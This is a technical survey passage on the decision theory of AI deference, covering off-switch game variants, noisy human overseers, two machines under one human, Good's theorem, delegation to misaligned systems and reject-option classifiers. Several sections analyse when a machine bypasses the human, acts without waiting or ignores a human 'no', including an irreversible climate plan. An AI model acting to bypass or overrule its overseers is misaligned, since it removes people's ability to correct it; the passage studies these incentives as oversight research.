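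In a variant of the file example, the best plan has the machine consult the person less often when the person knows more. There are three equally likely versions and two types of code. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the person can read only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine always to wait and the person to approve only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If the person can read the whole number, the pair can run the code in every case except the one worth −5, for an average of 1.33. To do this, the machine has to run type A without asking, because the person must press the switch on version 1.0 to stop type B and would stop type A too if the machine waited. Always waiting would then average only 1.17.

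Taking information away from the machine can also make it wait less. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, describes an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should wait unless there are many. If it cannot tell some from many, it should wait only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

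### Why communication can reduce waiting

In the original file example, the machine could tell the person which type of code it has. It could then always wait, and the pair would earn 2, the most any plan could achieve. The same holds whenever the machine can report everything it has seen, but may not hold with a more limited set of messages.

Extra messages can never lower the best joint payoff, because the two sides can ignore them and keep their old plan. But the best new plan may use the messages in a way that makes the machine wait less often.

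Garber and colleagues illustrate this with a table in which the machine sees one of three signals and the human sees one of four. With their printed payoffs, a plan in which the machine always waits ties with the plan they call best, so the version below changes three payoffs in the last column. All twelve combinations of signals are equally likely, and stopping the action is worth 0.

| Human sees | Machine sees A | Machine sees B | Machine sees C |
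|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the machine should always wait. The human then approves only on seeing 4, because the payoffs in each of the other rows add up to less than 0. The average payoff is 30/12, or 2.5, compared with 2.42 if the machine acted on C and waited otherwise.

If the machine can send one of two messages, its best plan is to wait on A and B, telling the human which it has seen, and to act on C without asking. The human approves on 1 and 4 after A, and on 2 and 4 after B. The average rises to 39/12, or 3.25. If the machine always waited, it would have to use one message for two signals, and the best such plan averages 3.17. With a third message, it has a separate message for each signal, and its best plan is again to always wait, for an average of 3.58.

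With one extra message, the machine waits in two thirds of cases instead of all of them. Making C more probable and shrinking its payoffs in proportion leaves the best plans unchanged, so this drop can be as large as we like.

Messages from the human can instead make the machine defer more. In another of their examples, the machine should wait 20% of the time if the human can say nothing, and 40% of the time if the human can first send one of two messages. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.3 with the messages.

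These plans require the human to draw the right conclusion from the machine's waiting. A human who ignores this clue can do worse with more information. Suppose an action has the following payoffs, with the human seeing the number and the machine seeing the letter.

| Human sees | Machine sees A | Machine sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who ignores the clue approves only on 1, since the payoffs for 2 average −0.5. The machine then cannot do better than waiting every time, which averages 0.33. If the human can tell only whether the number is 3, they approve whenever it is not 3, because the other four payoffs average 0.25. The machine then waits on A and switches itself off on B, which averages 0.5. A human who knows the exact number could also average 0.5 if they understood the machine's rule and so realised that it waits only on A.

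Bypassing the human is not obviously a fault in these games, since the best joint plan maximises the human's own payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that this payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, so a plan that is best by that measure can still be worrying. They leave open whether such cases are common in practice. Their examples prove that better information can reduce waiting, but give no reason to expect that it usually will.

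### Other models of human error

Softmax errors come from one particular distribution of noise. Benavoli and colleagues instead assume that the human compares the values of the proposed action and the status quo, each perceived with an independent, normally distributed error. If each error has standard deviation τ and the true difference in value is U, the human approves the action with probability Φ(U/(√2·τ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Their first paper omits the √2, but *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restores it.

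If the machine's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the status quo counts as 0, the expected payoff of waiting is

μ·Φ(μ/D) + (σ²/D)·φ(μ/D), with D = √(σ² + 2τ²),

where φ is the standard normal density. With no noise, D equals σ and the formula gives the payoff of waiting for an error-free human.

The comparison with softmax is fair if both humans respond equally strongly to small differences in value, which makes τ about 1.13β. With σ = 1 and β at 0.5, 1 or 2, the machine should wait only if |μ| is at most 1, 0.5 or 0.25 for softmax errors and about 1.11, 0.52 or 0.25 for normal errors. The σ²/(2β) threshold is therefore a good approximation for a human with normal errors too. The limits for normal errors are slightly wider because normal noise produces fewer errors about large values. A machine that is certain of U can only lose by waiting for a human with normal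 errors, exactly as with softmax errors.

A different kind of human never mistakes a large difference but cannot tell values apart if they differ by δ or less. Faced with such a pair, this human picks neither option. Benavoli and colleagues then treat the payoff as a set containing the values of both options, each reduced by a penalty ε for the imprecision. Waiting therefore has two expected payoffs. If the status quo stays in place in the unclear cases, it is worth

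E[U; U > δ] − ε·Pr(|U| ≤ δ),

where the first term counts U only when it exceeds δ. If the action goes ahead in those cases, waiting is worth E[U; |U| ≤ δ] more. A cautious machine waits only if the lower of the two payoffs is at least as good as the best fixed option, and a lenient one waits if the higher is.

This human is a much better overseer than the softmax human, because cases are unclear only when the value at stake is small. With μ = 0.48, σ = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.601 or 0.614, compared with 0.48 for acting. Even a cautious machine would wait unless the penalty were above about 0.45. A machine that knows U also has less reason to avoid this human. It loses by waiting only if U is within δ of 0. Otherwise the human is sure to choose correctly, so waiting ties with the best fixed option.

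In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues connect the two kinds of human. People who cannot tell two options apart but have to pick one will sometimes pick the worse one, so their choices will look noisy. Developers of language models often train them on human choices between two answers, usually without letting people say that they cannot choose. A machine trained on such choices may model people as noisier than they would be if they could decline, which would weaken its incentive to wait for them. People may also be unable to choose because the options serve different aims, in which case perceiving the options more carefully would not help.

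Consulting the human may also have a cost. Benavoli and colleagues let this cost grow with the length of the messages and measure it relative to the value of the status quo, because values learned from choices have no absolute scale. The cost to the human of teaching the machine up to that point is the same for all three moves, so it cancels out. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if Δ, calculated without the cost, is at least c, the extra cost of asking for a verdict.

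With an error-free human and a normal belief, Δ peaks at about 0.4σ when μ = 0, so the machine never waits if the cost of asking, c, is higher than that. With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, it waits only if |μ| is below about 0.90. For a softmax human with β = 1, the same cost lowers the limit on |μ| from 0.5 to about 0.23.

The following figures compare these humans for μ = 0.48 and σ = 1, where the best fixed option is to act, for 0.48.

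| Human | Payoff of waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.684 | 0.204 |
| Softmax errors, β = 1 | 0.487 | 0.007 |
| Normal errors, equally sensitive | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Cannot tell values apart within 0.5, penalty 0.1 | 0.601 or 0.614 | 0.121 or 0.134 |
| Error-free, asking costs 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.104 |
| Softmax errors, β = 1, asking costs 0.1 | 0.387 | −0.093 |

### Two machines and one human

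Agrawal and colleagues ask whether two machines that would each wait when alone still wait when one human oversees both. In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one machine. Campaign 1 is worth u₁ if only it runs, and campaign 2 is worth u₂ if only it runs. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and are together worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The human is a marketing manager who knows these values but makes softmax errors with β = 1.

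Each machine has a normal belief about each campaign, with mean 0.48 for its own, mean −0.48 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The machines choose at the same time. If one acts and the other waits, the manager decides whether to add the second campaign. If both wait, the manager can run both campaigns, either one, or neither. Each cell below gives machine 1's expected payoff, then machine 2's. These differ because the machines have different beliefs, although the actual payoff is the same for both.

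| | Machine 2 acts | Machine 2 waits | Machine 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Machine 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Machine 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other machine is off, each machine prefers to wait, expecting 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. If both are on, machine 1 prefers to act whether machine 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39) or acts (−0.10 against −0.18). Machine 2 prefers to wait if machine 1 waits, but to act if machine 1 acts (0.10 against 0.03). The only pure equilibrium, a pair of definite moves from which neither machine gains by departing alone, is for both to act. Each then expects less than if both had waited, −0.10 instead of 0.39 for machine 1 and 0.10 instead of 0.40 for machine 2.

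Agrawal and colleagues explain that if the machine waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the machine predicts will lose money. The manager loses that option once the machine acts.

The problem disappears if the two campaigns together are worth u₁ + u₂. When both machines wait, the softmax weights of the manager's four options then add up to

1 + exp(u₁/β) + exp(u₂/β) + exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) = (1 + exp(u₁/β))·(1 + exp(u₂/β)).

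Because the sum splits into a product, the manager in effect decides on each campaign independently, approving it as often as if it were the only one. The other campaign adds the same expected amount to a machine's payoff whether the machine acts, waits or switches off, so it cannot change which move is best. If each machine strictly prefers waiting when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for both to wait. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any beliefs and any number of machines.

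For other ways of combining values, they give a marginal-contribution rule. Let f(u₁, u₂) be the value of both actions together. If machine 2 acts, machine 1's action adds

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Machine 1 should then wait exactly when a single machine with an action worth z should wait. When payoffs add up, z is u₁. With the split budget, z is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and, if the two values are independent, a variance of 0.32. Machine 1 should wait only if that mean is at most the single-machine threshold of 0.32/2, or 0.16, so it acts. Machine 2's contribution has a mean of 0.576 and a threshold of 0.36, so machine 2 acts too.

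Pessimism about the other campaign is only part of the explanation. If machine 1 expected campaign 2 to be worth 0 on average, the mean of its own contribution would be 0.192, still above the threshold of 0.16. Sharing the budget reduces the expected contribution, but it reduces the threshold more, because the threshold depends on the variance. Machine 2 has the larger share of the budget and would wait under the same neutral belief, because its mean of 0.288 would be below its own, higher threshold.

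This failure occurs only if the manager makes errors. An error-free manager would always pick the best available combination, and a machine that waits only adds combinations to choose from. Waiting would then do at least as well as acting or switching off, whatever the other machine did and however the values combined. For a noisy manager, Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that payoffs are approximately additive. They call the additive result "knife-edge" because even a constant bonus or penalty for acting together can make it fail. With σ = 1 and β = 1, a machine with a mean of 0.4 stops waiting when the other acts if the bonus is 0.15. But a machine with a mean of 0.1 would keep waiting at any bonus up to 0.4, so approximate additivity may be enough for machines that are unsure whether their actions are good or bad.

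## Asking instead of handing over the decision

A machine that defers to a human has to accept the verdict, even when it has good reason to think the verdict is wrong. If it only asks, it still decides for itself. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth 2 and deferring to a human who is right 55% of the time is worth 1.5. Asking that human is worth 2, the same as acting at once, because the machine should go ahead whatever the answer. Even if the human says no, the probability that the action is good falls only from 60% to about 55%.

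### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who will use it properly. Neth notes that others had proved similar results, including Hosiasson in 1931 and Blackwell in 1951.

Suppose an agent has to choose from a finite set of options, and let E[f] be the expected payoff of option f on what the agent knows now. Choosing now is worth

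V₀ = max E[f],

where the maximum is over the options. If the agent asks first, it will hear exactly one of several possible replies. For each reply e, it will take the option with the highest expected payoff given e, so asking is worth

V₁ = Σ Pr(e)·max E[f | e],

where the sum is over the replies. The theorem states that V₁ is at least V₀.

For the proof, let f* be the best option now. After any reply e, the agent can still take f*, so max E[f | e] is at least E[f* | e]. Multiplying by Pr(e) and adding up over the replies gives

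V₁ ≥ Σ Pr(e)·E[f* | e] = E[f*] = V₀.

The two values are equal only if f* is still among the best options after every possible reply. A reply therefore has value only if it could change the decision.

The theorem does not require the reply to be correct. The agent learns that the human said yes, which may be weak evidence that the action is good, and gives it the weight it deserves. The assumptions concern the agent and the act of asking:

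- The agent maximises expected utility.
- Asking costs nothing and leaves the options and their payoffs as they were.
- The agent knows which reply it has received.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means replacing its probability for each event with the probability given the reply, and that it will then choose the best option.

If an agent can take every option the human could, asking is also worth at least as much as deferring, because the agent can always do what the human recommends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the machine's reasoning in the off-switch game as exactly analogous to Good's theorem. The analogy holds if the human never errs, because the machine then does best by following the verdict. Neth points out that it fails once verdicts can be wrong, because a machine that defers gives up the option of acting after a no. In the hotel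 example with a belief between −10 and 90, if 2% of verdicts are wrong, waiting is worth 39.68. Asking is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because the assistant would book whatever its owner said.

### What a yes or no is worth

With two options and a yes-or-no reply, the agent has only four plans: always act, never act, follow the reply, or do the opposite. Let F be the value of following. Doing the opposite is worth E[U] − F, because it carries out the action in exactly the cases where following does not. Asking is therefore worth

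max{E[U], 0, F, E[U] − F}.

In the ±10 example, if the human is right with probability r, following the reply is worth 10r − 4 and doing the opposite is worth 6 − 10r. Always acting is worth 2, so the reply is useless if r is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4, the reply is useful again because the machine can do the opposite. Deferring to a human who is right only 30% of the time is worth −1, but asking that human is worth 3, as much as asking one who is right 70% of the time, provided the machine knows that the first human is usually wrong.

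Asking becomes more valuable when the machine can do something other than follow or ignore the reply. Suppose it can also take a cautious version of the action, worth +4 if the full action is good and −1 if it is bad. This option is useful only when the machine is unsure, because the full action is better in good cases and doing nothing is better in bad ones. It is the best of the three options when the probability that the full action is good is between 20% and 60%.

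Suppose the human is right 70% of the time. The human says yes with a probability of 54%, in which case the action is good with a probability of about 78% and the machine should carry it out in full. If the human says no, the action is good with a probability of 39%, and the machine should be cautious. The yes cases contribute 0.42 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 3 to the expected payoff, and the no cases contribute 0.18 × 4 − 0.28 × 1 = 0.44. Asking therefore has an expected payoff of 3.44, compared with 3 for deferring to the human's choice between the full action and nothing.

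| How often the human is right | Deferring | Asking, two options | Asking, with the cautious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.36 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With three options instead of two, it becomes worth consulting the human who is right 55% of the time, because a small change in the machine's belief is now enough to change its decision. Once the human is right more than about 86% of the time, a no is convincing enough that the machine should do nothing, so the cautious option is no longer useful.

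### Learning from many orders

Repeated advice widens the gap between asking and deferring. If the machine could get three verdicts on the same action, each independently right 70% of the time, its best plan would be to follow the majority. The majority would be right about 78% of the time, making the plan worth 3.84. This gain depends on the errors being independent, because a human who has misunderstood the action will give the same wrong answer three times.

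The machine that Milli and colleagues study pools a person's orders in this way, even though the available actions change from round to round. Each action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The machine can observe the features, but only the person knows the weights. The person picks each order by the softmax rule, and the machine takes the action with the highest value under the weights it has inferred from all the orders so far.

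In the simulations, the weights were randomized at the start of each run, and the features of the ten actions were randomized every round. The noise level β was 2, while the values of the actions in a round typically had a standard deviation of about 3. The machine inferred the weights by maximum likelihood, picking those that made the orders most probable. It earned more than a machine that always obeyed, and its lead grew towards the maximum possible, the amount the human loses through errors. Over the same rounds it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were right.

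Such a machine follows its first order if any weights would make that order the best action, because those weights are then the most likely ones. Milli and colleagues prove that no other way of estimating the weights makes a machine more obedient to the first order. In simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, by contrast, a machine with a single best estimate never waited for the human. The results differ because Milli's machine forms its estimate after hearing the order.

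Maximum likelihood also protects the machine when it assumes the wrong noise level, β, for the human. The softmax formula depends only on the weights divided by β, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The machine that averages over all possible weights is best when its model is right, but a wrong β can change its ranking because its prior fixes how large the weights should be.

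When its model lacks some of the features, the machine may wrongly overrule a human who has considered all of them. Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this, in which the machine obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. With the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have. With only one feature, the best of the ten actions must be the one with the most or the least of that feature, so the model cannot explain an order for any of the other eight. If such orders are common, the machine concludes that its model is wrong and goes on obeying. In the simulations, this machine did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

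The test will not catch every error. A person who consistently gives safety too little weight would issue orders that fit the model well, so the machine would learn to undervalue safety too. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose by a softmax rule and that other models of error need the same study.

### Experts to trust with any decision

Asking may be slow or impractical, so it helps to know when an expert's choices are good enough to accept without review. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) look for the exact condition under which a person should expect an expert's choices to be at least as good as every fixed option, whatever the decision.

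Their expert has the same payoffs as the person deferring and always takes the option that is best by the expert's own probabilities. The person does not know these probabilities in advance. A softmax chooser is not such an expert, and could not meet the condition anyway, because it would sometimes choose a certain 8 over a certain 10.

The traditional philosophical standard for deferring to an expert, called Reflection, is that a person who learned the expert's probabilities would adopt them exactly. This is too strict when experts doubt their own expertise. For example, the best-informed person in a room may not be sure that they are the best informed. Someone who has just learned that they are is sure of it, and so cannot share all of their probabilities.

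Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

The condition is that if the person learned that the expert's estimate of X was at least t, the person's own estimate would also be at least t. They prove that a person should be willing to let the expert make any decision exactly when this condition holds.

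The proof is short for two options, A and B. Ties aside, the expert picks A when their estimate of A − B is above 0. Total trust then implies that the person also expects A to be at least as good as B in those cases, and the same holds for B when the expert picks B. Deferring is therefore at least as good as always taking A or always taking B. Conversely, suppose total trust fails for some X and t, and the expert must choose between X and a sure payment very slightly below t. The expert takes X whenever their estimate of it is at least t, but in those cases the person expects X to be worth less than the payment, so always taking the payment is better than deferring.

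If there are only two possible states, a and b, total trust holds when the expert's probabilities are at least as close to the truth as the person's in both states. Suppose the person thinks a and b are equally likely. An expert who is 90% confident of a when a is true, and 80% confident of b when b is true, meets the condition. An expert who is always 80% confident of the wrong state does not, and would lose every even-money bet on which state is true.

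With three or more states, comparing probabilities one proposition at a time is not enough. In one example, the person gives three states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states, respectively. The person values the bet at −0.26. The expert may have any of three sets of probabilities, under which the bet is worth 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6, so the expert is certain to accept it. Yet for every proposition, learning that the expert gives it at least a certain probability would lead the person to give it at least that probability too.

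Total trust also requires experts to allow for their own fallibility. In the example with the cautious option, suppose an expert's evidence points the right way 70% of the time. An expert who interprets it correctly will put the probability that the full action is good at 78% after favourable evidence and 39% after unfavourable evidence. This expert will choose the cautious action when the evidence is unfavourable, and deferring is worth 3.44, the same as asking. An expert who treats the same evidence as conclusive will never choose the cautious action, and deferring is worth 3. If the full action gained only 1 when good but still lost 10 when bad, deferring to the overconfident expert would be worth −0.78, which is worse than doing nothing.

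### Delegating to AI systems

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply total trust to delegation to AI systems, allowing for a system's aims to differ from its user's. They prove that a user willing to delegate every decision must expect almost perfect agreement with the system. If the user learned the system's beliefs and aims and then strictly preferred one act to another, the system would have to prefer it too. The proof assumes that the system knows its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible decisions is very wide. If the user and the system would disagree about two acts when the system has certain beliefs and aims, one can construct a choice between those acts that matters only when the system has exactly those beliefs and aims. The user does better by making that choice than by delegating it.

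Delegating only a limited set of decisions requires much less agreement. In one of their examples, a user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The system is badly underconfident. It gives 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. The decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At any price between 0.4 and 0.6, the system buys exactly when it is going to rain. At other prices, it does what the user would have done. The user therefore never loses by delegating, but asking for the system's probability is often better. At a price of 0.9, the system never buys, for a payoff of 0, but a user who heard its probability would buy whenever it gave 60%, for an average payoff of 0.05.

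In another of their examples, Bob has better information than Alice but different aims. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed for 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box, but he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If Alice delegates to Bob, she can expect 1.92. The published total for Bob leaves out two of his correct decisions, but the conclusion that Alice should not delegate is right. If she only asks what Bob would do, she can expect 2, because she should open the box even when he would not. If she asks which amount he has ruled out, she can expect 2.33. It is better to ask an adviser with different aims for evidence than for a recommendation, as long as the adviser reports the evidence honestly.

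Delegating can be better than asking if the system can do things that the user cannot. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. In their example, Alice can choose whether to open a box drawn at random from three. Bob has the same choice, but his box is drawn from five, including two that contain only gains. Both decide in the same way, but Alice's expected payoff is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9. Alice should let Bob play for her, even for a fee of 1, rather than ask for his advice, because advice would not give her access to the other boxes. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since some of the system's additional options may be harmful.

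### When the machine ignores the answer

A machine that only asks has no reason to stop people from answering, but it may carry on even if they say no. Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort". The off-switch game was meant to make machines safe without requiring designers to specify exactly what people want. But if human signals can mislead, a machine's response to them depends on its prior belief about what people want, and Neth thinks getting that prior right is probably just as hard.

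In the ±10 example, suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that the action is good, but the machine starts at 90%. The human is right 70% of the time. If the human says no, the machine's probability falls only to 79%, so it still acts. Acting is worth 8 and deferring 6 by the machine's initial probability, but acting is worth 2 and deferring 3 by the correct one. Good's theorem guarantees that asking does no harm only as judged by the asker's own probabilities, so a machine that asks can look worse than one that obeys when judged by more accurate probabilities.

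Neth also doubts that real machines would always value information. Exact conditionalisation is too demanding to compute in general, and any physical system has some chance of updating wrongly. If the machine in the opening example has even a small probability k of following the human's answer when it should ignore it, asking is worth 2 − 0.5k, which is less than acting at once. Asking may also change what people want, which the theorem assumes does not happen. Neth worries that a machine could then have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

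Milli and colleagues argue that a machine should ignore people who are probably wrong. Neth agrees when the machine's prior belief is reasonable, but the example above shows how important that condition is. Designers could instead make the machine certain that people never send misleading signals, but it would then do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, because people do lie about their preferences, even to themselves. Building only machines that maximise expected utility would remove some of the reasons to avoid information, but would also rule out machines that share many people's aversion to risk.

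Neth argues that even if such failures were rare, a single irreversible one could be catastrophic, and that misleading signals are in fact common. However unlikely misleading signals are, a machine can be confident enough in its plan to ignore a human's "no". This is less worrying if the machine gives enough weight to possible disasters. When the bad outcome in the earlier example was −50, a machine that was 90% sure of its plan still had reason to obey a human who was right only two thirds of the time. But the machine had to know how bad the outcome could be, and that knowledge is again part of its prior belief.

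Milli and colleagues' work suggests a better reply for decisions that recur. If the machine's model includes the truth as a possibility, enough orders will correct a bad prior belief, and having the machine obey at first limits the damage in the meantime. This does not help with a decision that comes only once. Neth's example, taken from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking, and people would have no later chance to correct the mistake.

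## Declining to answer when unsure

An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to decline the choice. Engineers call this the reject option in classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. C. K. Chow worked out when to use it in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and in a 1970 paper he described how it trades errors against rejections. His rule is to decline when confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers have since offered monkeys much the same choice, which also appears in exams that penalise wrong answers and in recent tests of language models.

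### Chow's rule

Suppose a case belongs to one of n classes, and the classifier knows the probability of each class given what it has observed. A correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs d, which covers whatever the rejected case needs next. Let m be the highest of the n probabilities. A classifier that answers should name the most probable class, for an expected cost of 1 − m. Answering is therefore at least as good as rejecting when 1 − m ≤ d, or

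m ≥ 1 − d.

If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. When its confidence m is exactly 1 − d, where d is the loss from a rejection as a fraction of the loss from an error, answering and rejecting have the same expected loss. Under some versions of the rule, such as the one in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the classifier then rejects.

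If the penalty d for a rejection is too high, rejecting is never useful. The probabilities of the n classes add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/n. If d is at least 1 − 1/n, the threshold 1 − d is at most 1/n, and every case meets it. With two classes, this happens once the penalty for a rejection is half the penalty for an error, because a coin flip would be right half the time. With ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, it happens once d reaches 0.9.

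Subtracting each cost from 1 gives a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 1 − d for a rejection. Answering is worth m, and abstaining is another option with a sure payoff. Randomising cannot help with this menu or any other, so the best rule answers or abstains with certainty in each case, apart from ties. By the added-option rule, a noisy chooser can still do worse with abstention on its menu than without it.

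### How errors trade against rejections

Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of error, 1 − m, is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 across the cases. Chow's rule answers the cases in which this probability is at most d. These are a fraction 2d of all cases, and their average error probability is d/2, so the rule answers a fraction d² of all cases wrongly.

| Cost of a rejection, d | Cases rejected | Errors, as a share of all cases | Errors, as a share of answers | Average cost |
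|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 9% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.09 |

Rejecting the least certain fifth of the cases removes 9 percentage points of error, because the classifier would have got 45% of them wrong. Rejecting the next fifth removes 7 points, and rejecting the most certain fifth would remove only 1.

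A similar relation holds for any spread of probabilities. If d rises slightly, the classifier answers a few more cases, each with an error probability of almost exactly d. For small changes, therefore,

change in error rate = −d × change in rejection rate.

Anyone who knows how the rejection rate varies with d can therefore add up these small changes to get the error rate without checking any answers. But Chow's relation holds only if the classifier has the true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems it usually doesn't.

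Rejecting at random is much less effective. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule rejects 60% of cases in the example and leaves errors in 4% of all cases. Rejecting a random 60% would leave errors in 10% of all cases, for an average loss of 0.22, which is worse than the 0.20 from rejecting everything.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) measures this kind of trade-off in language models that judge between candidate answers. For one model, Qwen, removing the randomness from its output cut wrong verdicts by about 12.8 percentage points and raised abstentions by about 14.7. If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, the average penalty changed by −0.128 + 0.147c. On these estimates, removing the randomness is better when c is below about 0.87. After allowing for sampling error, the data support that conclusion only for c below about 0.17.

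### When the confidence estimate is wrong

A classifier does not need exact probabilities to follow Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with d = 0.2, a top probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8. An error in the estimate matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. Even then, a small error adds little expected cost, because answering and rejecting have nearly the same expected cost close to the threshold. In the evenly spread example, setting the threshold too high or too low by x adds x² to the average cost, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01.

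Larger errors in the estimates can make the reject option worthless, and it then matters whether the estimates are biased or noisy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. The classifier should answer the easy cases and reject the hard ones, for an average loss of 0.125, compared with 0.225 if it answers everything.

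Now suppose the classifier is overconfident and assigns 97% confidence to easy cases and 85% to hard ones. Both figures are above the 80% threshold, so it answers every case. But it still ranks every easy case above every hard one, so raising the threshold to 90% brings the loss back to 0.125.

Noise is harder to correct. Suppose the classifier reports 95% confidence for cases it labels easy and 60% for the others, but mistakes one type for the other with probability q. Its average loss rises to 0.125 + 0.175q, and it is right on only (95 − 35q)% of the cases it labels easy. Once q exceeds about 0.43, that accuracy falls below 80%, and the classifier would do better to reject every case.

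| Confidence reports | Cost with the threshold at 80% | Cost with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Too high, but in the right order | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Type mistaken 30% of the time | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Type mistaken 45% of the time | 0.204 | 0.200 |

Noise can also cause overconfidence, because the classifier picks the class with the highest estimate. If two classes are equally likely but random errors make the estimates 60% and 40%, it will assign 60% confidence to an answer that is right half the time.

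*The Data Replication Method* also cites Fumera and others, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates contain large errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when a classifier is overconfident about one class but not another, since no single threshold corrects both, but they can't recover information lost to noise.

### Monkeys that could take a sure reward

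Monkeys cannot report a probability, but they can choose between a gamble and a sure reward. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of confidence associated with a decision by neurons*, had rhesus monkeys judge the direction of randomly moving dots. On some trials, the monkeys could decline to judge and take a small but certain reward instead.

Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) describe the task in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*. On each trial, some percentage of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. This percentage and the viewing time varied from trial to trial. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets. A correct choice earned a large drop of juice, while an error earned nothing and led to a short timeout. On a random half of the trials, a third target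 appeared during the delay. Choosing it always earned a smaller drop of juice.

Both monkeys in their data took the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. The published trial counts imply that each monkey took it on between a third and two fifths of the trials that offered it. When a monkey was offered the sure target but chose a direction instead, it was right more often than on equally difficult trials without a sure target. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, a later experiment with two monkeys, found the same difference (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

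Comparing accuracies is more informative than measuring how often the monkey opts out. A monkey could learn to take the sure target whenever the dots were hard to read. But among trials of equal difficulty, such a monkey would be no more accurate when it declined the sure target than when it was not offered one. To be more accurate, it must opt out on the trials where its own judgement is likely to be wrong.

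In a simple model, the monkey's impression of dots moving to the right is a normally distributed number with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The monkey answers "right" if the number is positive, so it is correct 69% of the time. If it takes the sure target whenever the number is between −0.5 and 0.5, it opts out on 34% of trials and is correct on 76% of the rest. If it opted out on a random 34% of trials, its accuracy on the rest would stay at 69%.

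The design also rules out some other explanations. The sure target appeared only after the dots disappeared, and the monkeys could not predict which trials would have it, so they could not have watched more carefully on those trials. The improvement held even for exact replays of the moving dots, so the monkeys cannot have been responding only to some feature of the display. Kiani and Shadlen found that the neurons representing the forming decision also carried information about how certain it was. All of this requires only an internal quantity that tracks the monkey's chance of being right and a choice that depends on that quantity, without the monkey having to reflect on its own mind.

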